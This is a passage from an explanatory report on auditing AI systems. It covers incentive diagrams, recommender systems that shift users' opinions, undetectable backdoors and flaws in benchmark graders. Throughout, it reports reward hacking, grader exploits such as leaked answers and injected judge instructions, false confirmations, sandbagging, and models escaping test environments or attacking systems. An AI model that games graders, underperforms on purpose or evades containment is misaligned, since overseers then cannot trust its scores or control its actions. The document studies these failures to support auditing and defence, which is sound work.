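To illustrate the second path with invented numbers, suppose the booking tool has failed, so nothing the agent writes will solve the problem. A pleased customer gives five stars and a displeased one gives two. If an honest report of the error pleases 20% of customers, it earns 2.6 stars on average. If a false confirmation pleases 90%, it earns 4.7. The problem stays unsolved in both cases, so the whole gain of 2.1 stars comes through the customer's mood. The formal definition makes the same comparison by setting X to what it would have been under a different decision, holding the decision's other effects fixed, and checking whether expected utility changes.

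One half of the proof is simple. If no path runs through X, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the agent gains nothing through X, whatever the numbers are. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues show that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive, though others may not. If a false confirmation also pleased only 20% of customers, because the rest checked their bookings before rating, the agent would gain nothing by lying, but the diagram would be the same. A reviewer who finds a path therefore knows that an incentive is possible and worth investigating.

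Now suppose the airline changes the reward. After each chat, a program compares the booking database with what the customer asked for and gives the agent 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The airline still collects ratings but no longer trains on them. The customer's mood no longer has an arrow to the reward, so no path to the reward runs through it. When the booking tool fails, a false confirmation and an honest report both score 0. A reviewer can therefore establish, without running any conversations, that a false confirmation never scores higher than an honest report, which was not true under the old reward.

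The new reward scores lying and telling the truth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent that had already learned to confirm everything might well keep doing so. To discourage this, the airline would also have to reward accurate reports.

There is also the question of whether the diagram is right. Angry customers might leave before the agent finishes the booking, in which case mood affects whether the problem gets solved, and a path through mood exists after all. That one is fairly harmless. A worse one runs through "what the customer asked for". The models that Williams and colleagues trained sometimes cast doubt on the trip when a booking failed. If the customer then says "never mind", and the program uses the customer's latest request, an empty database counts as a match. The agent can earn its reward by talking people out of flying:

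message → customer's request → reward

The airline could cut this path by basing the reward only on what the customer requested before the agent wrote anything, since the agent cannot influence that request. But some customers change their minds for good reasons, and the agent would then lose reward for booking what they now want.

A missing path therefore rules out an incentive only if the diagram contains every arrow that matters. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers must know the causal relationships, and add that many follow directly from design choices. The link from ratings to reward, for example, is in the code, but reviewers have to think of the link from the agent's remarks to the customer's request themselves. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. The theorem covers a single decision, so to apply it to a long conversation, a reviewer has to treat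 the choice of the whole policy as one decision.

The same diagrams can show which information an agent has reason to use. In one of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The diagram assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects later grades, and that gender affects neither. The best predictor then ignores gender but uses the school, so race affects its predictions even though it is not an input. An auditor who read only the list of inputs would probably worry about gender. Removing the school from the inputs removes the predictor's incentive to respond to race, but presumably makes it less accurate.

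### Recommender systems that change their users

A system that recommends articles and earns reward for clicks has a path much like the one through the customer's mood. The articles may change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked for this path in researchers' published designs and found that it is easy to draw a diagram that leaves it out. The systems typically record a user's past clicks, choose an article and earn reward from the next click. If a reviewer draws one node for each of these variables, the diagram has no node for the user's opinions, so no path can run through them.

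Kasirzadeh and Evans use two imaginary students to show why a causal model of a recommender system needs a variable for the user's interests. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system's records for the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Users' interests affect their clicks but aren't in the records, and recommendations may change those interests. Adding the variable gives a path from recommendation to interests to later clicks to reward.

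The path means that the system could learn to manipulate users, though Kasirzadeh and Evans note that it might not. To find out, they simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five kinds of user, from "strong left" to "strong right". Based on research on social media, they programmed the simulated users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side.

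The system learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles to the same user, who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not try to influence the centrist, since it could not gain by doing so. It used the same strategy with simulated users that were not in its training.

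Tests of the output could easily have missed this. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar reward, so a company watching its click rate would have seen nothing odd. A sample of recommendations might even have looked balanced, because left-wing readers were getting right-wing articles. To recognise the strategy, an auditor would have to follow users over whole sessions and already suspect, as the diagram suggests, that their opinions were part of the mechanism. The simulation shows that a standard learning algorithm can find and use this effect if real readers respond as the simulated ones did, but it doesn't show that they do.

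Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender system for predicted clicks, using a separate model of what the user would have clicked on before seeing any recommendations. The system then can't increase its reward by changing the user's interests, but Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that this works well in practice. People's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. If someone took up politics, a system using an old model of their tastes would keep showing them too little political content. Updating the model from their clicks would let the system's influence on their interests affect its reward again.

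### Incentives that come from the training procedure

Parts of a design other than the reward function can also create incentives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three easily confused properties of an incentive. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, revealed if the training procedure can discover this, and pursued if the system behaves that way. A developer may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden.

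Krueger and colleagues tested agents on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The agent is trained to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many agents now learned to cooperate with their future selves. The reward had not changed, but learners that had cooperated were benefiting from it when the selection step compared scores, so selection favoured them.

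In a simulated news recommender, the same addition raised accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. An auditor who tested only accuracy would have judged the new version an improvement. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender. A short-sighted form of Q-learning with no selection step kept cooperating in three of five runs, so even a design that looks short-sighted needs checking.

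Suppose the airline trains ten versions of its agent on the repaired reward, which uses the database check, and then releases the one that customers rate highest. Customers' moods again affect which agent is selected, so the incentive to influence them returns, even though the reward code doesn't include ratings. A reviewer who wants to rule out an incentive therefore has to examine every step that selects among versions, including decisions made in meetings.

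Some developers are trying to design incentives out of their systems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to set up a later reward that it doesn't deserve. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that an agent designed this way has no control incentive over later states and rewards.

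In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, so an auditor who compared the two by measured reward would have picked the wrong one.

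MONA's guarantee is limited because the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about a single action. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy for this reason. A MONA version of the airline's agent could still gain from a false confirmation if the overseer believed it. The guarantee also requires that the overseer's estimate not depend on what happened after the action, because otherwise the multi-step cheating can return. A reviewer can check this condition in the training code, so it is a good subject for a compliance claim.

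### Regulating agents by how they are built

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) goes much further and argues that design should settle the matter for one class of agent, long-term planning agents. Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen for the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024, gave the paper's definition: algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The central example is a reinforcement learning agent that maximises reward far into the future. The argument runs roughly as follows.

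1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind will be very good at maximising its reward.
2. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so it can expect more reward if it removes their control.
3. It would therefore probably take an opportunity to escape human control.
4. A test that offers a real opportunity is dangerous, because the agent might succeed. A test that offers a fake one is uninformative if the agent recognises it, because the agent does best by behaving well until its release.

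Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The first three steps describe a path in a diagram that runs from the agent's actions, through people's control of the reward, to the reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss the same path as a reason for concern about advanced systems.

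Both halves of the fourth step now have some evidence. Mythos 5 attacked a real project during a test, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised tests, which suggests that tests can be uninformative. But tests also exposed Mythos 5's recklessness and o3's covert actions, so the fourth step undermines confidence in a pass without making a failure less informative.

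Cohen answers in the interview that tricking agents into revealing themselves will work until one of them sees through the trick. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tests work on the best agents of the day, but those results wouldn't apply to an agent that recognises the tests. This seems right, but it doesn't tell a regulator when agents have become able to recognise them, and the proposal defines that threshold only as "sufficiently capable".

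Those words are hard to apply. A regulator can't tell whether they fit an agent by testing its capability alone, because the agent may fail on purpose, as o3 did in the chemistry test. Cohen suggests listing the dangerous capabilities and estimating what resources and training would produce them, using the amount of computation as a crude proxy. When asked for a figure, Cohen mentioned 10 to the "20 something" operations and then perhaps 10 to the "30 something", which differ by a factor of about ten billion.

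It is also unclear which systems count as long-term planners. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and in 2024 described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and rather weak reinforcement learning. An agent like Mythos 5, which was trained in both ways and works through long hacking tasks, is a much more troubling hybrid. A law would have to state how much reinforcement learning, and over how long a horizon, makes a system a long-term planner.

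Another objection is that the rule would ban safe systems. Cohen agrees, and says that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but would ban them until somebody knows how to tell them apart from unsafe ones. The proposal therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, and it is much easier to defend in that form. Developers would need some way to show that a system is safe, and analysing its design is an obvious candidate.

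Cohen has proposed one design that might qualify. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximises only its reward within the current episode. To leave, the person must press a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may fully understand how its words could affect the outside world, but if the room really is sealed, those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for many uses.

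Other proposals use different criteria. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) accepts the dilemma about testing but proposes regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate. Sanders and Casar's September 2026 bill in the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by their capabilities, such as matching people across a broad range of tasks or planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition covers a dangerous system however its developer built it, but regulators would have to rely on testing again to measure the capabilities. If the definition were based on design, they could check the training code instead, but a developer might reach the same capabilities with a design the definition doesn't cover.

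The first step has a more basic difficulty. Like every inference from a diagram to behaviour, it assumes that an agent trained to maximise reward will in fact pursue reward.

### When the policy pursues something else

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs through a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. In this example of goal misgeneralisation, the reward had always been for collecting the coin, but the policy had learned to go right, which had the same result in training.

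The reward function had no flaw for a reviewer to find. The diagram would not have helped either, because it describes what an optimal policy would do in a given environment, and in the training levels, running right did as well as an optimal policy.

A careless output test could miss the problem too. In an experiment from *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, which might pass for a mediocre attempt at the right goal. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may just reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When observed, that agent did not seek out the coin and carried on past it.

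Reviewers can sometimes spot the danger in the training data. Anyone who looked at the training levels would have seen that the coin never moved, so an agent could not learn from them the difference between "get the coin" and "go right". The remedy in this case took little effort. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the agent learned to find the coin anywhere in the level when the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels. The airline could make the same mistake if every customer in its training chats was entitled to the change they asked for. An agent rewarded for making correct changes might learn to make any change a customer requests.

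Goal misgeneralisation weakens Cohen and colleagues' argument, because a capable agent might not pursue its reward and so might have no reason to seize control of it. But if training can produce a policy with some other goal, a reviewer also can't conclude from a well-designed reward that the agent is safe. How far current models pursue their reward is an empirical question that training records can help answer.

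### What no general method can decide

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what a reviewer can learn about an agent's goals by analysing the finished program. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. No general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

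Suppose an auditor checking the airline's $100 refund cap had a tool that could read any agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent would ever exceed the cap. For any program Q that has no access to payments, the auditor could write an agent that runs Q and pays out $1,000 if Q finishes. This agent would exceed the cap if and only if Q finishes, so the tool could determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the tool cannot exist.

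Code review can still work, because the theorem is about a tool that handles every possible program, and an auditor needs an answer about only one. The auditor can also insist on a design that is easy to check. If a single function makes all the airline's payments and rejects any amount above $100, a reviewer can prove that no payment will exceed $100, whatever the model outputs. The reviewer should state that this limits each payment and not the total, since the agent could still make three payments of $90. An auditing tool may also return "cannot tell", and a regulator can refuse to approve whatever it can't verify.

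The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a neural network of fixed size that reads inputs of limited length, since someone could in principle try every input. In practice, there are too many possible inputs to try.

A result from cryptography is more troubling for auditors because it concerns what they can find with realistic amounts of computation. A backdoor is a planted fault that makes a model misbehave only on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient method will detect. The paper proves a weaker and a stronger version of this result, both under standard cryptographic assumptions of the kind that online banking already relies on.

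"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two results about what auditors can miss. First, for any model, a trainer can produce a backdoored version that nobody with only black-box access can efficiently distinguish from the original. Second, some backdoors remain undetectable even to auditors who have the architecture, the weights and the training data. This second result covers only certain learning algorithms, which train on randomly generated features, and large language models are not built that way. Both results are about classifiers, and neither gives any reason to think that such backdoors are common or arise by accident. They do show that no inspection of a finished model, however thorough, is guaranteed to reveal every fault.

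More recently, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that backdoors planted only through the labels of corrupted training examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. To plant one, the attacker has to get the model to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn any rule planted this way by repeating the procedure. Experiments on four language models fitted this result.

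Kaneko's result applies to reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. An auditor who has never seen the backdoor triggered has no examples to learn from. The result also does not refute the 2022 theorems, because the backdoors in those theorems do not enter through labels.

In the second of those theorems, the trainer can follow a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data and needs to control only the random numbers used in training. An auditor who supplied those numbers and repeated the training would remove that control. This might be practical for a small classifier, but for a large model it would take about as much computation as the original training, so the auditor would do better to be involved before training starts.

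## Inspections of reward and evaluation code

A grader is usually much easier to inspect than the model it scores, because it may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, whereas nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. An auditor can show that a grader is flawed by finding just one wrong answer that it accepts or one right answer that it rejects.

The same inspection works for reward functions and evaluation functions. A flawed reward function may teach a model to behave badly, while a flawed evaluation function gives a misleading result even if the model is behaving well.

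### Inspecting a grader step by step

Suppose the airline asks a coding agent to write a program that calculates refunds. The instructions are to refund the full fare if the customer cancels at least 24 hours before departure and half the fare otherwise, but never more than $100. The grader runs the program on three cases and passes it if it prints exactly the expected text each time.

| Fare | Hours before departure | Expected text |
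|---|---|---|
| $80 | 48 | 80 |
| $60 | 2 | 30 |
| $90 | 30 | 90 |

The auditor starts by listing everything the score depends on: the program's output in these three cases, the expected answers, and the software that runs the tests and reports the result. No case has a fare above $100, so the score doesn't depend on the cap.

The next step is to find out which of these the agent can read or change. If the agent works in the folder that holds the tests, it can read the answers. If its program runs alongside the grader, it may be able to alter the result before the grader reports it. An incentive diagram would show both as paths from the agent's actions to its reward that don't require a correct calculation.

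The auditor then builds counterexamples. A program that leaves out the cap passes all three tests, and so does one that hard-codes the three answers. A correct program that prints "30.00" instead of "30" fails, although the instructions don't specify decimal places.

The auditor repairs the grader by moving the tests to a separate machine and copying only the finished program there. The repaired grader compares amounts as numbers, and its tests include a $300 fare, a cancellation exactly 24 hours before departure, and several hundred random cases that the agent cannot see in advance.

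Finally, the auditor checks that honest solutions still pass. Suppose one new test has a customer cancelling a $300 ticket two hours before departure, and the auditor forgets the cap and enters $150 as the expected refund. Every correct program will fail that test. Running the new tests on a reference solution, a program already known to be correct, would reveal the mistake. Several independently written solutions are better than one, because a correct program may differ from the reference in ways that don't matter.

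Real graders have other kinds of flaws too. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews past incidents and sorts their causes into eight types.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the grading |
| Leaked answers | The agent can reach the reference solution |
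| Running submitted code | The grader executes something the agent wrote, with the grader's own permissions |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a report that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers or internet access that the task doesn't require |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords earn the score without the right answer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
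| Manipulable judge | The agent's answer contains text that a language-model judge treats as instructions |

### What the audits found

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The agent maps how the grading works, searches for the eight types of flaw, and builds a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

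BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a few of those that affected every task caused most of the damage. In SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, the grader relied on test results from an environment that the agent's submission could change.

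Attackers can often find such flaws without seeing the grader's code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) describes an audit in which three models tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. A language model judged whether each passing run had cheated, and the researchers found no false alarms in the first 49 affected tasks they checked by hand. The audit found exploits in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. One task, to set up a working virtual display, had at least three weaknesses, so blocking one would have left the others open.

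The number of exploits an audit finds depends on the attacker. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that professional developers had screened for faults. The models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference patch on the same inputs, and counted a task as hackable only if their behaviour differed.

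| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs on any input tried | Tasks where it differs on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same for every attacker, so a hackability rate means little unless the auditor names the attacker. The right-hand column uses a stricter standard because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Without comparison to the reference, the 22.4% would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the attacker's only passing patches were the correct fix. Attackers that hadn't seen the reference wrote the correct fix even more often, in 31% of their passing "exploits". The 49 tasks come from only two software projects, so none of these figures is a good estimate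 for coding tasks in general.

These audits looked for wrong answers that pass grading, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also looked for correct answers that fail. Its tool, BenchGuard, prompts a language model to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and to report contradictions. In one task, the instructions required drugs to be written in a chemical notation, but the grader searched for their ordinary names.

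BenchGuard found 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. For under $15, five models together found 83.3% of the 24 problems that experts had independently identified in 50 bioinformatics tasks. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. A faulty grader can therefore also cause a poor test result.

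### Fuzzing and repair

Fuzzing means feeding software large numbers of odd or faulty inputs to see what breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to graders. The method corrupts answers in known ways, such as giving a tool the wrong values, and runs each through both the grader under review and a stricter one. When only the grader under review accepts a wrong answer, the auditor has found something to fix.

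Ray tried this on graders with realistic bugs added deliberately. The graders accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. Because the bugs were planted, these figures don't measure how common such bugs are, but the tests do show which repairs help most. A tool call is a structured message like the one the airline's agent sends to pay a refund. A grader that checked only whether the required fields were present accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187, and three further checks on the message's format reduced it to zero.

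A grader may also reject every wrong answer simply because it can't read any of them. This happened with one existing tool, which rejected all 80 faulty calls Ray gave it. An auditor should therefore report how many answers the grader could read and how many right answers it accepted.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the known exploits, and 61.9% of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct patch. In the version of the experiment that did not check for such failures, a language-model judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

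Zeng and colleagues got much better results by building the checks into the repair process. They first moved grading to a separate environment. One model with access to the grader's code then searched for exploits, while another repaired the grader. The process accepted a repair only if a reviewer found that it had not weakened the tests, stored honest solutions still passed, and a model starting from scratch could still solve the task honestly.

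On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than those making the repairs, cheated successfully in 69.9% of attempts before the repairs and 12.1% after. Its honest success rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without the checks on each repair, it fell to 71.2%. When Opus 5 could read the repaired grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%. The repaired graders were therefore still quite weak, and the 12.1% figure depends partly on keeping their code secret.

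Patching cannot fix some benchmark designs. In the study by Wang and colleagues, patches nearly always stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack often found another. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks, and repeated rounds of patching brought it below 10% in all four. The other benchmarks generally had riskier designs, such as running the agent and grader in the same process.

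A benchmark can still have flaws after extensive repairs. Rajan reports that engineers spent 404 hours on a new version of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attackers then found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) criticises the usual practice of checking a benchmark once and discarding bad tasks, and argues for continuous repair. If a benchmark is repaired continuously, an auditor should record which version of the grader produced each result.

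### How a flawed grader invalidates a test result

Let s be the share of tasks an agent really solves, f the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and g the share of right answers it rejects. The reported pass rate, r, is then

r = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

If the agent solves 40% of tasks, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the reported rate is 50%. The agent need not have cheated. An auditor who has measured f and g can work backwards:

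s = (r − f) / (1 − f − g)

This correction works only if f is the same for the agent's wrong answers as for those the auditor used to measure it. An agent that has learned what the grader accepts will have a much higher f. As f approaches 1, the reported rate approaches 100% almost regardless of how many tasks the agent solves.

The alternative is to check individual passes, as *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did. It used a language model that reads the task and the agent's solution and writes tests for requirements the solution may violate. A test refutes a pass if it checks something the task asked for, the reference solution passes it, and the agent's solution fails it. Anyone can rerun the test to check the verdict.

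Across five coding benchmarks, Yao and colleagues refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passes (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. They refuted 43.5% of passes on one of the benchmarks, DeepSWE, whereas Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong passes out of 1,344 (0.9%) from the DeepSWE leaderboard.

The two audits used different models and runs, but their results probably differ more because of what each counted as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 542 solutions (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Two language models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12. An auditor should decide which departures from the instructions count as wrong before seeing the results, because the choice can change the rate of wrong passes from under 1% to over 40%.

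A flaw in the grader removes the evidence for a compliance claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. If the airline's program passed every refund test but no test had a fare above $100, the auditor should report the refund cap as untested. Running saved programs or transcripts through the repaired grader is often enough. If only the scores were saved, someone has to repeat the tests.

The auditor's own tools need the same scrutiny. One of Rajan's repair experiments used a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of its 20 target exploits were not the ones Rajan had verified. No error message appeared. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways benchmark audits can fail silently, and asks auditors whose results inform governance to publish a record of their own errors and corrections.

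### Graders that are language models

An auditor cannot predict a language model's verdicts by reading code. If a language model judges whether the airline's agent showed empathy, the auditor can read the judge's instructions, see what information it receives, and check whether it might mistake part of the agent's message for an instruction. The auditor then has to test the judge on answers whose correct verdict is known, and these tests have the same limits as any other behavioural test.

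*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias does not. If the empathy judge prefers long apologies, an agent trained on its scores can score higher by apologising at length, whether or not customers feel better.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it can be exploited. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language models that judge a maths answer by comparing it with the correct one. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the tested model's usual answers, but it accepted a single punctuation mark as correct on 63% of problems and an introductory phrase with no answer after it on 61%. Auditors should test graders with empty, irrelevant and manipulative answers as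 well as plausible mistakes.

The judge should also be tested on answers that the people who tuned it have not seen. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of examples, but it agreed 51.9% of the time on the full set. The same project accidentally included a test case that no honest agent could pass. Some runs reported a perfect score, including on that case, which showed that the agent had cheated. After the developers removed the opportunity to cheat, the same agent scored 68.1% on one set of tests. An auditor could deliberately include impossible cases to detect this kind of cheating.

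A program, rather than the judge, should check any fact it can, such as whether a refund went through. Rajan's judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it predicted that a new test would block an exploit and running the test could check the prediction.

### Which flaws a model learns to use

Finding a flaw in a grader does not show that any model exploits it. Exploiting such a flaw is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. To measure how often models do this, some researchers plant flaws that software can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 tasks, and recorded every time an agent opened these files. The study tested five models with five different prompts, for a total of 2,225 runs.

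When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol used the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A vague request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the vague request raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the model still opened the folder in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read it. These rates are lower bounds because the monitoring misses every other kind of exploit, and it records access but not intent. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it.

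A model that avoids one flaw may still exploit another, so a clean result on one planted flaw is weak evidence about the rest. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in text-based games and found an average hack rate of 17.2% across 12 models. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file, but it exploited a programming bug in 28% of runs.

If the grader supplies rewards in training, the auditor also needs to know which flaws the model is likely to learn. Training can reinforce an answer only if the model produces it and the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply these two probabilities to get a flaw's "exposure". In their experiments, the model gave 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of rewards for using a flaw at the start of training is

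256 × (chance that the model produces the answer) × (chance that the judge accepts it)

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 1,000 answers. With 256 answers per training step, the model is rewarded for it about 0.23 times per step on average. If the judge accepts another kind only 30% of the time, but the model produces it in 5% of answers, the average is 3.84 times per step. The model should therefore learn to use the second flaw first, although the first looks worse in an inspection of the judge.

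In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Exposure predicts only which flaw the model exploits first, and in some runs another flaw later overtook it.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model these answers before training, because it produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses on its own. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Even with it, exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where a false pass is often the only success among several attempts and so has a large effect on training. An auditor who wants to predict reward hacking therefore needs samples from the model as well as the grader's code.

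Weak tests in the reward code may do little damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a preregistered experiment that trained a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about 100 other, stronger tests per task. Each version of the training ran five times. On new tasks, the models trained with the stronger tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points. The upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 set before the results came in.

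The original tests did reward wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per task to find tasks on which wrong answers passed. On these tasks, 45.9% of the answers that earned a reward during training failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Across all tasks, about half of the rewarded answers that failed the stronger tests contained real bugs, and most of the others failed because of faults in those tests or similar problems. But the share of such answers did not grow, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Two other small models showed much the same pattern. Weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without training the models to make more of them.

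*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a far more worrying result from a much larger model. Anthropic deliberately trained the model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments (tasks together with their tools and graders) that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

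The two results are compatible. Zhang's models were small, trained for 400 steps, and mostly made errors that passed by chance. Anthropic chose environments that models had exploited or that its reviewers had found hackable, so passing could involve cheating. An auditor should therefore check whether a grader's flaw lets wrong answers through by luck or only through a deliberate trick, and treat the second kind as much more serious. Neither experiment shows how much harm a few hackable graders do in a large and mostly sound collection.

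In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of the environments for faults including hackable graders and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repairing them. It suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents in which its models entered real computer systems. Anthropic says its audits of the models before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe.

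Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An auditor who confirms only that a company scans its graders would miss this, so auditors should also examine a sample of the dismissed warnings.

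## Reviews of how a model was trained

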